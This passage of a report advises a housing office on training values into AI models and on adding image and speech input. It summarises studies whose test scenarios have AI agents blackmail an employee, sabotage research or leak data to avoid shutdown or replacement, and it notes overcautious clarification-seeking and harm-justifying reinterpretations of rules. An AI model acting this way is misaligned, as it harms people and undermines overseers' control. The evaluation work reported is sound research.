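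Bai and colleagues then ran RL with AI feedback. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each request, and a model chose the better one according to one of the principles. The researchers trained a preference model on these choices and on people's choices about helpfulness, then used it to score the assistant's answers during RL. Crowd workers found the resulting assistant less harmful than equally helpful ones trained on human feedback. It was also less evasive, because it explained its objections where earlier assistants had often simply refused.

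### Documents, examples and RL together

In the 2022 method, the model learns from answers and scores but not from the constitution's own text. Anthropic now also teaches the content directly. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a mix of synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), supervised fine-tuning on careful answers to difficult questions, and RL in varied situations. Anthropic has used these techniques on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

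In SDF, a model writes documents that resemble pretraining text, and the developer trains on them by ordinary next-token prediction. Some of Anthropic's documents discuss how Claude behaves and why, and others are stories about AIs that act well. A housing office could generate staff newsletters, training manuals and short stories in which an assistant admits that it can't work out what a tenant is entitled to and explains why a guess would have hurt them.

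Documents seem to teach a constitution's content better than conversations do. Kutasov and colleagues turned the same material into questions and answers, trained separate models on each version, and found that the models trained on documents recalled the constitution more accurately. They suggest that a model picks up most of its knowledge from documents during pretraining, and learns from conversations mainly how to use it. A model trained on conversations full of unfamiliar facts might also learn that the assistant makes things up. This explanation fits the results, but they haven't tested it directly.

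### Why examples should give reasons

Anthropic measured the effect on behaviour using fictional scenarios in which an AI agent can reach its goal by doing something seriously wrong. In one, the agent reads in company email that an employee is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. The agent can blackmail him or accept the shutdown. In other scenarios, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did the wrong thing in 22% of runs.

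The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 scenarios very similar to the test, keeping only responses in which the assistant behaved well. This only reduced the rate to 15%. They then generated the responses again with extra instructions about honesty, rules and human oversight, and removed those instructions before training. The assistant behaved well in the new responses too, but more of them discussed the ethics of the choice.

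| Training data | Approximate size | Misaligned acts |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test, good behaviour only | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Near-copies of the test, with ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, scaled up | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

The most useful result for a buyer comes from training on conversations in which a person faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. A caseworker at the housing office, for example, might ask whether to backdate a form so that a tenant doesn't lose a month's benefit. These conversations look quite unlike the test, yet three million tokens of them worked as well as 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of Anthropic's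 broader alignment test.

Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on near-copies of the scenarios used to test for blackmail, and the model almost stopped blackmailing. But it still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations very different from its training. An office that trains a model on its own acceptance test could likewise get a pass that doesn't show how the model behaves in other situations.

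A model split the constitution into sections, wrote a dilemma for each, improved the question and drafted an answer. It then reread the whole conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrote the answer to fit that section more closely. Most of the quality came from this rewrite. The misalignment rate was 19% without it, compared with 2% without the step that improved the questions, which is within the margin of error.

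### What documents add to examples

Examples show a model what to do, but they often fit more than one principle. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with two copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model. They trained each copy on documents explaining the same cheese preferences. One set of documents attributed the preferences to a belief that good things should be affordable, and the other to a liking for American culture. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations, in which the assistant prefers, for example, cream cheese to Brie.

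The models learned different values from the same conversations about cheese. The first model then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The fine-tuning had covered none of these topics. Models trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations showed the values less strongly.

The housing office's examples have the same ambiguity. If the assistant says "I don't know" in 500 training conversations, the model might learn that it should be honest with tenants, that it should avoid legal liability, or that housing questions are too hard for it. Documents that explain why it should say this could make it more likely to learn the intended lesson.

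Li and colleagues also tested agents in scenarios where an AI could harm people or leak data to avoid being replaced. They trained the models on 41 million tokens of documents, then on ordinary single-question conversations. Misaligned acts fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on conversations that included the model's reasoning, without the documents, reduced the rates only to 48% and 14%. But with enough of this reasoning data, fine-tuning alone matched the document method in Qwen3-32B, and both brought the rate close to zero. So the documents may mainly reduce the number of examples the buyer needs, at least on a test where near-zero rates are this easy to reach.

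How the office writes its constitution may also matter. Li and colleagues compared five bare rules with two longer versions, one that explained the values behind each rule and one that added detailed sub-rules. Both additions reduced misaligned acts, but explanations were better at preventing the model from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify doing harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases with bare rules, 12% with sub-rules and 2% with explanations. If a manual contains only the rule "do not estimate entitlements", it would probably help to add a paragraph about what happens to a tenant who budgets around a wrong figure.

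At Anthropic, training on a large set of constitutional documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail and no later example showed the wanted behaviour in a similar situation. Kutasov and colleagues then ran RL on several versions of a small Claude model. The versions trained on constitutional documents started ahead of the version without them and stayed ahead. That RL rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also promoted, so later training on unrelated skills would be a harder test.

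These experiments give buyers reason to worry about renaming the assistant. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Models trained on the constitution also gave somewhat different answers when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. If the office gives its assistant another name, it should use that name in the training documents and test the model under it.

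### Experiments on released models

Anthropic had a developer's access in all of its experiments, but others have added constitutions to models that anyone can download. Li and colleagues' Qwen experiments also started from finished releases. Even the comparison model, *qwen-3-32b-baseline*, was a rank-64 LoRA adapter on the released Qwen3-32B, according to its model card.

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three released assistants with 4 to 8 billion parameters to take on each of 11 characters. The characters ranged from sarcastic to deeply caring, and one was deliberately malicious. Each character's constitution was a list of about ten first-person statements. A larger model with the constitution in its prompt wrote the preferred answers, and the small model's own unprompted answers were the rejected ones. After direct preference optimization (DPO)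 on these pairs, the small model generated 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers fine-tuned it on both. All the training used LoRA.

When told to stop role-playing and answer naturally, models that got their character from a system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant, while the trained models mostly kept the character. In another test, the original model wrote the first reply in a conversation and the trained model continued it. A classifier scored how recognisable the character was, with 1 as the maximum. The fully trained models scored 0.86 to 0.95, compared with 0.66 to 0.84 for models that had DPO but no training on their own reflections.

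Maiya and colleagues report that training caused little or no loss of ability, except with the malicious character. But the Qwen model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to about 47% or 48% with each of the two benevolent characters they tested. The other two models changed much less, and Qwen improved considerably on a different benchmark. The office should check factual accuracy after training a model on values, even if those values are only kindness and honesty.

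The content of the constitution also matters. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with four constitutions. Three followed schools of ethics that judge actions by their consequences, by duties or by good character, and the fourth told the AI to be subordinate to humans. Each version used only 1,000 training examples, half about safety and half about ordinary help. A larger model had revised the examples to fit the constitution.

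Before this training, the model gave harmful answers to 92.1% of requests in a safety benchmark. Afterwards the rate ranged from 4.4% with the constitution based on good character to 15.8% with the subordinate one. Versions whose safety examples covered only harassment or only illegal acts gave harmful answers to between 9.5% and 35.8% of all requests. The harassment-only versions refused most requests about chemical and biological harm, although the researchers had removed such requests from the training data.

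The models learned the specific ethics in their constitutions as well as a general tendency to refuse. After training on harassment examples alone, the model with the duty-based constitution responded that it must uphold obligations whatever the consequences, while the model with the consequence-based constitution responded that it depended on the outcome. The pattern was less clear for the model with the subordinate constitution, partly because its responses were so hedged.

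These results show that training on a thousand examples can generalise, but large gains were easy because Mistral had no safety training beforehand and most ethical systems support refusing harmful requests. A finished assistant already refuses such requests. Teaching it to notice the tenant's heating would be a smaller and more specific change, so it isn't sensible to expect a gain of 80 percentage points.

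*Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) comes closer to the buyer's situation because it describes adding a value that developers had mostly neglected. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a released assistant, on about 2,500 documents linking AI assistants with compassion for animals. The resulting model scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, while a version trained on questions and answers about animals scored 40%. The comparison is uneven because the first model was trained on about 5.1 million relevant tokens and the second on only 190,000.

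The advantage then disappeared with ordinary instruction training. After 2,500 examples, the scores were 47.9% and 41.7%. After 5,000, they were 52.2% and 51.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. An office that teaches a model its values first and local procedure afterwards could lose the values in the same way.

### Whether later training washes the documents out

A larger experiment had a better result. Researchers midtrained Nemotron-3-Super, an open-weight base model with 120 billion parameters, on documents based on Anthropic's constitution. They extracted 40 values from the constitution and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 394 million tokens of documents about them. They trained four versions of the model on constitutional documents in different orders, with or without explicit reasoning, and a control version on only ordinary text. The researchers tested every version after midtraining,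 then after SFT, and finally after fine-tuning on school mathematics.

The constitutional versions blackmailed less often than the control at all three points, by 18.5, 18.7 and 17.5 percentage points. They also continued to do better on questions about AI safety, and their general abilities were no worse. The order of the documents and the added reasoning made little lasting difference.

Right after midtraining, the constitutional versions also did better when a user pushed back over two turns, when two values conflicted, and when the prompt suggested that nobody was monitoring them. They lost these advantages after SFT. The housing office's model would still admit doubt by default after further training, but it would do no better than an ordinary model when a tenant insists on a figure.

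The experiment didn't include a version of the model that learned the same content during SFT, and such a version might have done just as well. The experiment therefore can't show that a constitution has to go in early. Its post-training was also far smaller than a commercial developer's and included no RL.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports discouraging results from a test of much heavier post-training. Researchers took a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini. They midtrained one copy on 340 million tokens of fictional scenarios in which AIs behave well, and another on a similar set in which AIs behave badly. A third copy had no midtraining. All three then had SFT and RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning.

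On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the copies still differed in the expected order. In ordinary conversations, the difference between copies trained on good and bad examples mostly vanished, and in agent tasks all three copies behaved about equally well on average. In one conversation test, the copy trained on bad behaviour did better than the one trained on good behaviour. OpenAI suggests that training on stories about alignment may make the subject more prominent to a model, however the stories end. In the blackmail test, however, the copy trained on good behaviour did better.

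The two experiments are less contradictory than they look. OpenAI's documents were fiction about AIs in safety scenarios, without a constitution explaining a set of values. OpenAI also deliberately left safety examples out of post-training, so nothing later in training connected the documents with the assistant's own conduct. Li and colleagues got their large improvements by combining documents with matching conversations, and either alone produced much smaller ones. At Anthropic, later RL rewarded the same values as the documents. Most plausibly, documents influence how a model interprets later examples, and their effect fades without those examples. An office that plans heavy training on entitlement calculations should therefore mix value examples into that training as well.

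### What the training costs

The rule of six operations per parameter per token gives the compute for the 394-million-token corpus:

6 × 120 billion × 394 million ≈ 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP

Grok 4's training run used about 1.8 million times as much compute as the constitutional training. At the chip speeds and rental prices that Denain and Wu assume, the constitutional training would cost between about $340 and $1,600. This estimate is too high if only some of the parameters are active for each token. It also counts the whole corpus, though the versions with reasoning had only 258 million tokens of it and those without had 137 million. But the researchers mixed in ordinary pretraining text, which adds to the cost. Even with ten times as many tokens, one run would cost less than $20,000.

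Smaller versions cost very little to train. Li and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 41 million tokens, which takes about 7.9 × 10^18 FLOP and costs less than $50.

Writing the documents would probably cost more than training on them. Generating 394 million tokens with GPT-6.2 Sol, at $10 per million, would cost about $3,900 before any review or rewriting. GPT-6 Luna would cost about $200, but the documents might be worse. Three million tokens of advice would cost $30 for a single draft and perhaps a few hundred dollars with every stage of criticism and revision. All of these costs are small compared with the cost of running a private copy of a model like Ergo.

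Inserting the office's documents before a closed model's post-training would make compute expensive again, because the developer would have to repeat all its post-training and safety testing.

### Skill and data

Google DeepMind found part of the work hard even with the model's weights, chips and expert staff. Its interpretability team tried to give Gemini 3 Flash a set of positive traits, using methods adapted from both Anthropic projects. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote difficult situations for each trait, responded to them, and then criticised and refined its responses.

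Fine-tuning on these conversations improved results on all four safety tests, although each test differed from the training in some important way. In one, the model played a therapist while another model played a client with escalating delusions. In another, an auditing model tried for five turns to make the model act against a trait, changing tactics as it went. Midtraining on documents improved results on most of the tests and often added to the gains from fine-tuning.

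The documents took far more effort. The team spent many staff weeks on them without a positive result, and midtraining often severely damaged the model's abilities. Some early models could list the traits when asked but did not reliably show them in conversation. The researchers suspect that starting from a pretrained checkpoint helped. When they started from a finished assistant, training on the documents could make it lose the ability to use tools, which in a test looked much like a principled refusal to act.

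Training examples that looked fine individually also taught the model the wrong behavior. The team wanted the model to ask for clarification when a request was ambiguous, and every training example showed it doing so sensibly. The trained model then asked for clarification about everything, including "What is 1+1?". The housing office could easily make the same mistake by ending every example with the assistant admitting that it doesn't know. The model may then stop answering questions it could have answered correctly.

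To find recurring patterns in the data, the researchers had a model read batches of examples, list the patterns and count how often each occurred in the whole dataset. They also mixed the new conversations with the general SFT data that Google used for Gemini, which helped preserve ordinary abilities. For teams on a budget, they recommend saving the most expensive model for the critique and rewriting stage, which agrees with Anthropic's finding that the final rewrite mattered most.

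An outside buyer can copy the pattern check and the rewriting, but it doesn't have Google's general SFT data, so it has to use public instruction data or generate its own. It also needs staff who can tell a good answer from one that only sounds principled. Otherwise, the model's rewrites will determine how the office's principles are interpreted.

### What access allows

Access is the main obstacle for a customer of a closed model. The customer can put its constitution in the prompt and, if the supplier still sells fine-tuning, train on example conversations. That covers the part of the method that worked most reliably for Google DeepMind. But hosted fine-tuning has no stage for long documents, so a customer who wants SDF needs a service such as Amazon's Nova Forge.

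| Step | Customer of a closed model | User of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Train on constitutional documents | Only through a service that sells earlier checkpoints | Yes |
| Train on example conversations | On a few models, while the supplier allows it | Yes |
| Run RL with scores based on the constitution | By invitation, for example on GPT-5 through Microsoft | Yes, with its own training software |
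| Start before the developer's post-training | Only through a service that sells earlier checkpoints | If the developer released a base model |
| Keep the result | Until the supplier retires the model | Indefinitely |

A closed model usually comes with its developer's values already trained in. A buyer that adds its own constitution to them can't be sure which the model will follow where the two conflict. This matters most to a buyer that rejects some of the developer's values, as the Pentagon did when it objected to Claude's constitution.

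An open-weight user can avoid much of that by starting from a base model, but must do all the post-training itself. Starting from the released assistant is easier and keeps its skills, but risks the damage Google DeepMind saw. The LoRA experiments on models of up to 32 billion parameters suggest that this risk is manageable when the training is light. None of these studies shows the same for an outside buyer working on a model the size of Ergo.

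The housing office could reasonably start by training a released open-weight model on a few million tokens of advice conversations. It should compare the trained model with the original model given the constitution as a prompt, since prompting costs almost nothing and may be enough. Documents are worth adding to the training data if the trained model behaves well on familiar questions but generalizes wrongly to unfamiliar ones.

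## Adding images and speech to a model trained without them

Any language model can read a constitution, because it is text. The housing office also receives scanned rent statements, photos of mould and recorded phone calls, which a text-only model such as Ergo can't process. The office can convert them to text, attach an image or sound component to the model, or buy a natively multimodal model, which learned from images and sound during its own training. Nobody can make a model natively multimodal after training, but an attached component may still give it similar abilities.

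### Captions and transcripts

A pipeline needs only ordinary API access. One model captions the image or transcribes the recording, and software passes the text to the language model along with the tenant's question. The office can replace either model without retraining the other, and staff can read exactly what the language model received.

This works well when the text holds everything that matters, as in a clear call about opening hours. But if the caption leaves out a detail, even a very capable language model can't recover it. Information theory expresses this as the data-processing inequality:

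I(fact; answer) ≤ I(fact; caption) ≤ I(fact; image)

I stands for mutual information, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. Suppose the fact is the amount owed on a rent statement. The captioning model works only from the image, and the language model works only from the caption, so each step can lose information about the amount but cannot add any. The language model can still guess from general knowledge of rents, but it would make the same guess for any statement with the same caption.

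Tone of voice is a common loss. Suppose many tenants say "It's fine, I can manage without the heating", and half of them mean it while the other half are in distress. Their transcripts are identical, so a transcript carries 0 bits about which group a caller belongs to. A model that reads it will be right about half the time. If a listener can tell from the tone in 90% of calls, and is equally accurate for both groups, the recording carries at least this much:

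1 + 0.9 × log₂(0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1) ≈ 0.53 bits

The office could have the transcription tool add notes such as "voice shaking". If those notes indicate the right group in 80% of calls, the language model can be right in at most 80% of calls.

A pipeline doesn't have to stop at one caption, though. The language model can ask a vision tool for the figure in the bottom row, then ask whether anyone has written next to it. The limit then depends on all the tool's replies together:

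I(fact; answer) ≤ I(fact; all replies) ≤ I(fact; image)

Each good question can bring the limit on what the model can learn closer to what the image contains, which largely answers the objection when the model knows what to ask. But if a tenant photographs a letter in front of a mouldy wall, a model that asks only about the letter won't learn about the mould. More questions also won't help if the tool misreads the same digit every time.

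*ResVision* (2026) provides some evidence on how much a second look at an image helps. It gave four models that can already see images extra tools for resizing and inspecting them. Across 29 benchmarks, the models scored 1.6 points higher on average with a basic agent setup than when answering directly, and the new tools added another 2.3 points. The gains were largest in mathematics and logic, while scores on general visual questions changed little. A text-only model might gain more from asking repeated questions because it starts with less information about the image, but it has to choose those questions without seeing the image.

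### Attaching an encoder

Late fusion replaces the caption with an encoder, a network that turns an image or recording into lists of numbers. A typical image encoder divides a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 256 squares and produces one list for each square. A small network called a projector then converts each list into the form the language model uses for its tokens. The language model processes the result together with the question:

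model's input = projector(encoder(image)) + the question's tokens

The data-processing inequality applies here too, because the language model receives only what the encoder passes on. But 256 long lists of numbers can carry far more information than a few sentences, and nobody has to decide in advance which details to put into words.

LLaVA, a research model from 2023, is the best-known early example. Its developers used a projector to connect an existing image encoder to an existing language model, and trained the combination in two steps. First they trained only the projector, on images with captions, and left the weights of the encoder and the language model unchanged. Then they trained the projector and the language model together on conversations about images, still leaving the encoder unchanged.

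The first step alone is now enough to give a very large text model useful vision. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) connected the image encoder from Kimi K2.6 to GLM-5.2, an open-weight text model with 743 billion parameters. They froze both and trained only a projector with 50 million parameters, first on 131,072 conversations about images and then with RL on 16,384 mathematics problems presented only as pictures.

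MMMU-Pro contains university-level questions in many subjects, and BLINK tests basic visual perception. The researchers also gave the model the same questions without the images to find out how much the images helped.

| Test | Random guessing | Without the image | With the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 12.2% | 42.3% | 56.8% |
| BLINK, questions with one image | 41.9% | 41.7% | 50.9% |
| BLINK, questions with several images | 37.1% | 37.8% | 39.6% |

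GLM-5.2 answered many MMMU-Pro questions correctly without the image, so its 56.8% score with the image overstates what the encoder added. The same method worked better on the newer GLM-5.3, which scored 62.9% with the image and 41.9% without it. The image helped most when it contained data that the question didn't repeat. In accounting, for example, it raised GLM-5.2's score from 36.7% to 56.7%, which is encouraging for an office that wants a model to read rent statements.

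The model gave no usable answer to 44.5% of questions with several images, compared with 1.7% when it received no images. Lee and colleagues had trained the projector only on single images, and that training didn't give the model the ability to compare images.

More training on a particular task can help. After training on 1,000 examples of matching points between two pictures, accuracy on that task rose from 26.2% to 56.4%. Counting accuracy rose only from 40.0% to 45.8%. In these tests the researchers combined the pictures into one image, which avoids part of the original problem. Training on one task barely reduced performance on the others.

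An office that already runs a text model could afford this training. The researchers also trained projectors for four much smaller Qwen3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Supervised training for the 32-billion-parameter model covered at most 1.3 billion tokens, so the usual rule for estimating training compute gives an upper limit of about 2.6 × 10^20 FLOP. That would cost roughly $300 to $1,500 at the prices and chip speeds that Denain and Wu assume, not counting RL or failed runs. But Kimi K3 wrote the training conversations, and it can already read images, so an office that could run it might not need to add vision to another model.

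Freezing the language model also keeps its answers to text-only questions the same. If the office has trained its principles into the model, adding a projector won't erase them. But the projector is a poor place to train new principles. Lee and colleagues note that any behaviour it conveys acts like an instruction in the prompt, so a stronger prompt can override it.

### Whether a separate encoder limits the model

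A buyer can get native training only by commissioning a model or choosing one already trained that way. In the strictest version, one network learns from text and image patches from its first training step, without a separately trained encoder. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, a survey by An, Lu and colleagues (2026), argues that this allows deeper interaction between the kinds of data. It says late fusion leaves the language model without access to raw signals and limits what the different kinds of data can share.

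The reasoning is plausible, because a frozen encoder can't learn to keep a detail that the language model needs. But the survey's introduction states the limit without citing an experiment that measures it. Its categories are also hard to apply. The survey defines late fusion as separate encoders and projectors feeding a language model, and excludes it from native modelling. Kimi K2.5 has an encoder, a projector and a language model in that order, yet the survey counts it as native.

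*Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) found no such limit when developers train everything together. The team trained 457 models, most with 0.3 to 4 billion active parameters, on 250 million to 600 billion tokens. Some models had a separate image encoder (late fusion), while others fed image patches almost directly into the main network (early fusion). The usual training mixture was 45% captioned images, 45% documents that mix images and text, and 10% plain text.

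The two designs improved at nearly the same rate as compute increased:

loss ∝ compute^(−0.049)

Under this rule, ten times as much compute reduces prediction error by about 11%. The models without an encoder did slightly better at small sizes, and the difference shrank as models grew. After fine-tuning, models with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 47.6% on questions about images if they had no encoder and 46.8% if they had one. The models without an encoder also trained faster and used less memory.

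These results are evidence against the idea that a separate encoder inherently limits a model. They don't directly test the housing office's approach, because every model in the main comparison learned from images from the start, while the office would begin with a language model that had already finished training on text.

### Adding images late in training

Other experiments vary when images enter training. Many of these papers also call this timing "early fusion" or "late fusion", even when every model has a separate encoder. A buyer who reads that early fusion performed better should check whether the paper compared model designs or training schedules.

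In one small test of when to add images, Shukor and colleagues continued training a 1-billion-parameter language model already trained on more than 2 trillion text tokens, and compared it with a model trained on images and text from scratch. The model trained from scratch caught up on captions within 100 billion multimodal tokens, but could need up to 1 trillion to catch up on mixed documents and plain text. The researchers suggest that starting from scratch may still be more efficient overall once the original text training is counted. A buyer who can download a trained language model doesn't have to do that text training, so continuing from the existing model makes more sense.

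Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) tests the schedule more directly by comparing models trained on the same total amounts of text and image data. Because these totals were fixed, images made up a larger share of the remaining training when they were introduced later.

| When images were added | Image share from then on | Visual knowledge | Visual reasoning | Reading text in images | Text knowledge |
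|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 10% | 25.8 | 43.8 | 65.7 | 45.5 |
| Halfway through | 20% | 25.0 | 40.7 | 64.1 | 43.9 |
| After 80% of training | 50% | 24.2 | 39.0 | 61.5 | 43.1 |

Starting early gave better results on all four measures, including a lead of almost five points on visual reasoning. But the late model still had most of the ability, so the schedule made a moderate difference.

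Kimi K2.5 itself wasn't trained on the best schedule in this table. Kimi Team started with a nearly finished checkpoint of the text-only Kimi K2 and an encoder already trained with a smaller language model. They briefly trained only the projector that connects the two, then trained the encoder and language model together on about 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and images. They call the result a native multimodal model, although its language model was first trained on text alone. A buyer who requires "native multimodality" therefore needs to define the term.

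The resulting model was competitive with the best models of its time. It scored 78.5% on MMMU-Pro, compared with 81.0% for Gemini 3 Pro, 79.5% for GPT-5.2 and 74.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. On BLINK it scored 78.9%, while GLM-5.2 with its added projector got about 44% across all questions. The language models and test settings differed, so training method explains only part of these gaps. But GLM-5.2 used an encoder from the same model family, which suggests the encoder wasn't the main limit. Training the whole system on far more data probably mattered more.

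This is the best evidence that vision can be added late and still reach frontier quality, but it was very expensive. At the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, training 32 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. That is nearly as much as Kimi K2's original pretraining, whose estimated cost is $4 million to $17 million.

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), from a team led by researchers at Meta, makes a stronger case for adding visual data early. In one experiment, models trained first on 0 to 800 billion tokens of text alone, then on an equal mix of text and visual data until they reached 1 trillion tokens in total. Visual results got much worse as the text-only stage got longer. However, the models that started visual training last saw only 100 billion visual tokens, compared with 500 billion for those that started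 first, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of starting late from the effect of training on less visual data.

In a larger experiment in the same paper, the researchers trained models with 13.5 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens and introduced images either at the start or after 60% of training. The amount of visual data was the same in both cases. The early model scored slightly higher than the late one on average, both on visual understanding (41.4% to 40.7%) and on language (52.9% to 51.8%).

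The paper also reports a possible cause, which it calls vision laziness. Researchers put five models through text-only training of different lengths, then gave each the same amount of mixed training. The longer a model had trained on text alone, the less attention it gave the image when answering. It could apparently rely on what usually follows such a question. In the housing office, such a model might give a typical rent for the area when the scan shows a different figure.

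More training can probably make a model less likely to ignore images. Kimi Team found that their model sometimes ignored images after fine-tuning on text alone. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks that it could solve only by using the images, and its visual scores rose steadily. Its scores on three text benchmarks also rose by about two points.

Adding images late in training can also make a model worse at language. In *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026) trained models with 300 million and 1 billion parameters, each with a pretrained image encoder, on a fixed budget of 56 billion tokens. They varied how long the language model trained on text before they added captioned images. When the last stage contained only captioned images, the larger model's error on ordinary text nearly doubled, from 3.03 to 5.85. When 22% of that stage was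 text, the error rose only to 3.16. An office that trains its language model on photos should therefore include ordinary text in the same training stage.

The late models predicted captions better, perhaps because they had just trained on so many of them. This advantage was 40% smaller in the larger model, and the late models weren't consistently better at answering questions about images. Liew and colleagues therefore recommend introducing images early. Their results also show buyers that a vendor's figures on caption quality are weak evidence of whether a model can answer questions about a picture.

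### Speech

A model that takes in recordings directly should have an advantage over one that reads transcripts, because a recording keeps tone, hesitation and background noise. The data-processing inequality implies that this information is available, but not that the model uses it. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared speech models with pipelines that transcribe speech and pass the text to the same language model, so that a better language model couldn't explain any difference. In most of the ways companies now use them, the speech models behaved like expensive pipelines. A text version of the speech could be read from their internal activity, and the models depended on this text to answer.

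Speech models also did worse than pipelines in noise. When the noise was as loud as the speech, their advantage in clean recordings reversed by up to 7.6%. A tenant calling from a busy street may get a better answer from a pipeline with a good transcription tool. If the office wants a model that notices distress, it should check that the model responds differently to the same words in different tones.

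Speech is hard to add partly because a word that may take one token in text takes many short fragments of sound when spoken, and no single fragment carries the meaning. Cuervo, Moumen and colleagues (2026), in *LF2AR*, tried to address this problem in language models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. They added two layers before the language model to combine sound fragments into larger units. Two more layers after it turned the result back into sound, with access to both the general meaning and the fine detail. They then trained the whole system on a 160,000-hour collection of speech.

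Cuervo and colleagues ran a similar experiment with pictures of written text. Since the words were the same in both forms, any drop in performance had to come from the new form of input. In both experiments, the extra layers made the model's internal activity more like its activity for written text and improved its scores on language tests. The researchers also note that adapted models often do worse on content given as sound or pictures than on the same content given as text, and can forget text skills. Their method reduces the first problem in small models, but they didn't test it on a model near the size of Ergo.

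### What current models take in

Public information about native training is uneven. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* lists Google's Gemini, Meta's Llama 4 and Kimi K2.5 as models trained with vision from the start, although Kimi K2.5's own report describes a later start. Liew and colleagues cite Mistral Large 4 as an example of a model trained with images from the start or early in training. Among the leading closed models, the public case for native training is therefore clearest for Gemini.

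GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 could read images, but when they learned to do so can't be determined from test scores. A buyer who needs to know this about their successors, such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, should ask the developer for a written statement. GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and Ergo are text-only, so their users need a pipeline or an added encoder for images or speech.

Even multimodal models often lack an input or output that a buyer wants. In the comparison by An and colleagues, Kimi K2.5 and the 31-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 accept text, images and video, but not sound. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 accepts all four but produces only text. Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni accepts the same inputs and can produce speech as well as text. LongCat-Next accepts and produces text, images and sound, but not video.

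The comparison has no column for sensor data, such as readings from boilers or damp meters. This hardly matters for slow readings, because a pipeline can write 24 hourly temperatures as 24 numbers without losing any information. A vibration sensor that takes 10,000 readings a second produces 600,000 numbers a minute, which is usually too many to send as text. The office would have to summarise them first or train an encoder for that sensor. Training one would require the office's own examples, because few models have learned from such data.

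### When an added encoder is good enough

For many office tasks, a pipeline is enough, and the language model doesn't need to process the page image. If an office only needs the amount, date and name from a standard rent statement, a tool can extract those fields and staff can check them against the scan.

An added encoder is worth considering when the answer depends on layout or appearance and the office has a good reason to keep its text model, such as principles it has already trained into the model. Results for GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 suggest that this can work well for questions about a single image. The office should compare the model using the encoder with the same model given no image, and with the same model given a caption instead. If the encoder doesn't clearly beat the caption on the office's own documents, the captioning pipeline is preferable because it is easier to maintain.

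The cheap version is much less suitable for comparing photos of a flat before and after a tenancy, counting damaged fittings or noticing mould that nobody asked about. These tasks depend on using several images, perceiving fine detail or detecting problems the prompt doesn't mention. Extra training may fix a particular weakness, as it did for matching points, but the office would need examples of each task. It would usually do better to download a model whose developer has already trained the encoder and language model together on a large amount of data. For these tasks, that joint training probably matters more than whether training included images from the start.

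## How long added properties last and what customisation damages

An office that has trained its principles into a model will probably train that model again, perhaps to teach it new benefit rules or improve its arithmetic. Each round of training changes weights that the principles may depend on. Some researchers argue that a property lasts longer if the model learned it during pretraining, but a buyer of a finished model can't change how it was pretrained.

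### Whether early safety training lasts longer

In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues tested this idea on models with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web text for harmfulness and had a model rewrite harmful passages to explain the danger. They turned the worst passages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, and into articles about why such requests are wrong. For one version, they also inserted a warning tag throughout harmful text.

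All the models then went through similar post-training, which included examples of refusals, and they looked about equally safe. The differences appeared after the researchers fine-tuned them on harmless school mathematics.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered after mathematics fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
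| Safest text, rewritten text and refusals | 25.1% |
| Safest text, rewritten text, refusals and moral education | 20.0% |
| All of these, with warning tags and software that steers away from them | about 8% |

Training only on the safest text gave a worse result than training on ordinary web text, perhaps because the model never learned how to respond to harmful requests. The best result depended partly on software that discards continuations likely to lead to the warning tag. A buyer can use that software only if they control how the model generates text, so 20.0% is a better estimate of what the weights alone provide.

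The experiment doesn't separate the effect of training on safety material early from the effect of training on a large amount of it. Maini and colleagues created about 100 billion tokens of rewritten text for pretraining, and no version of the model received that much safety material later.

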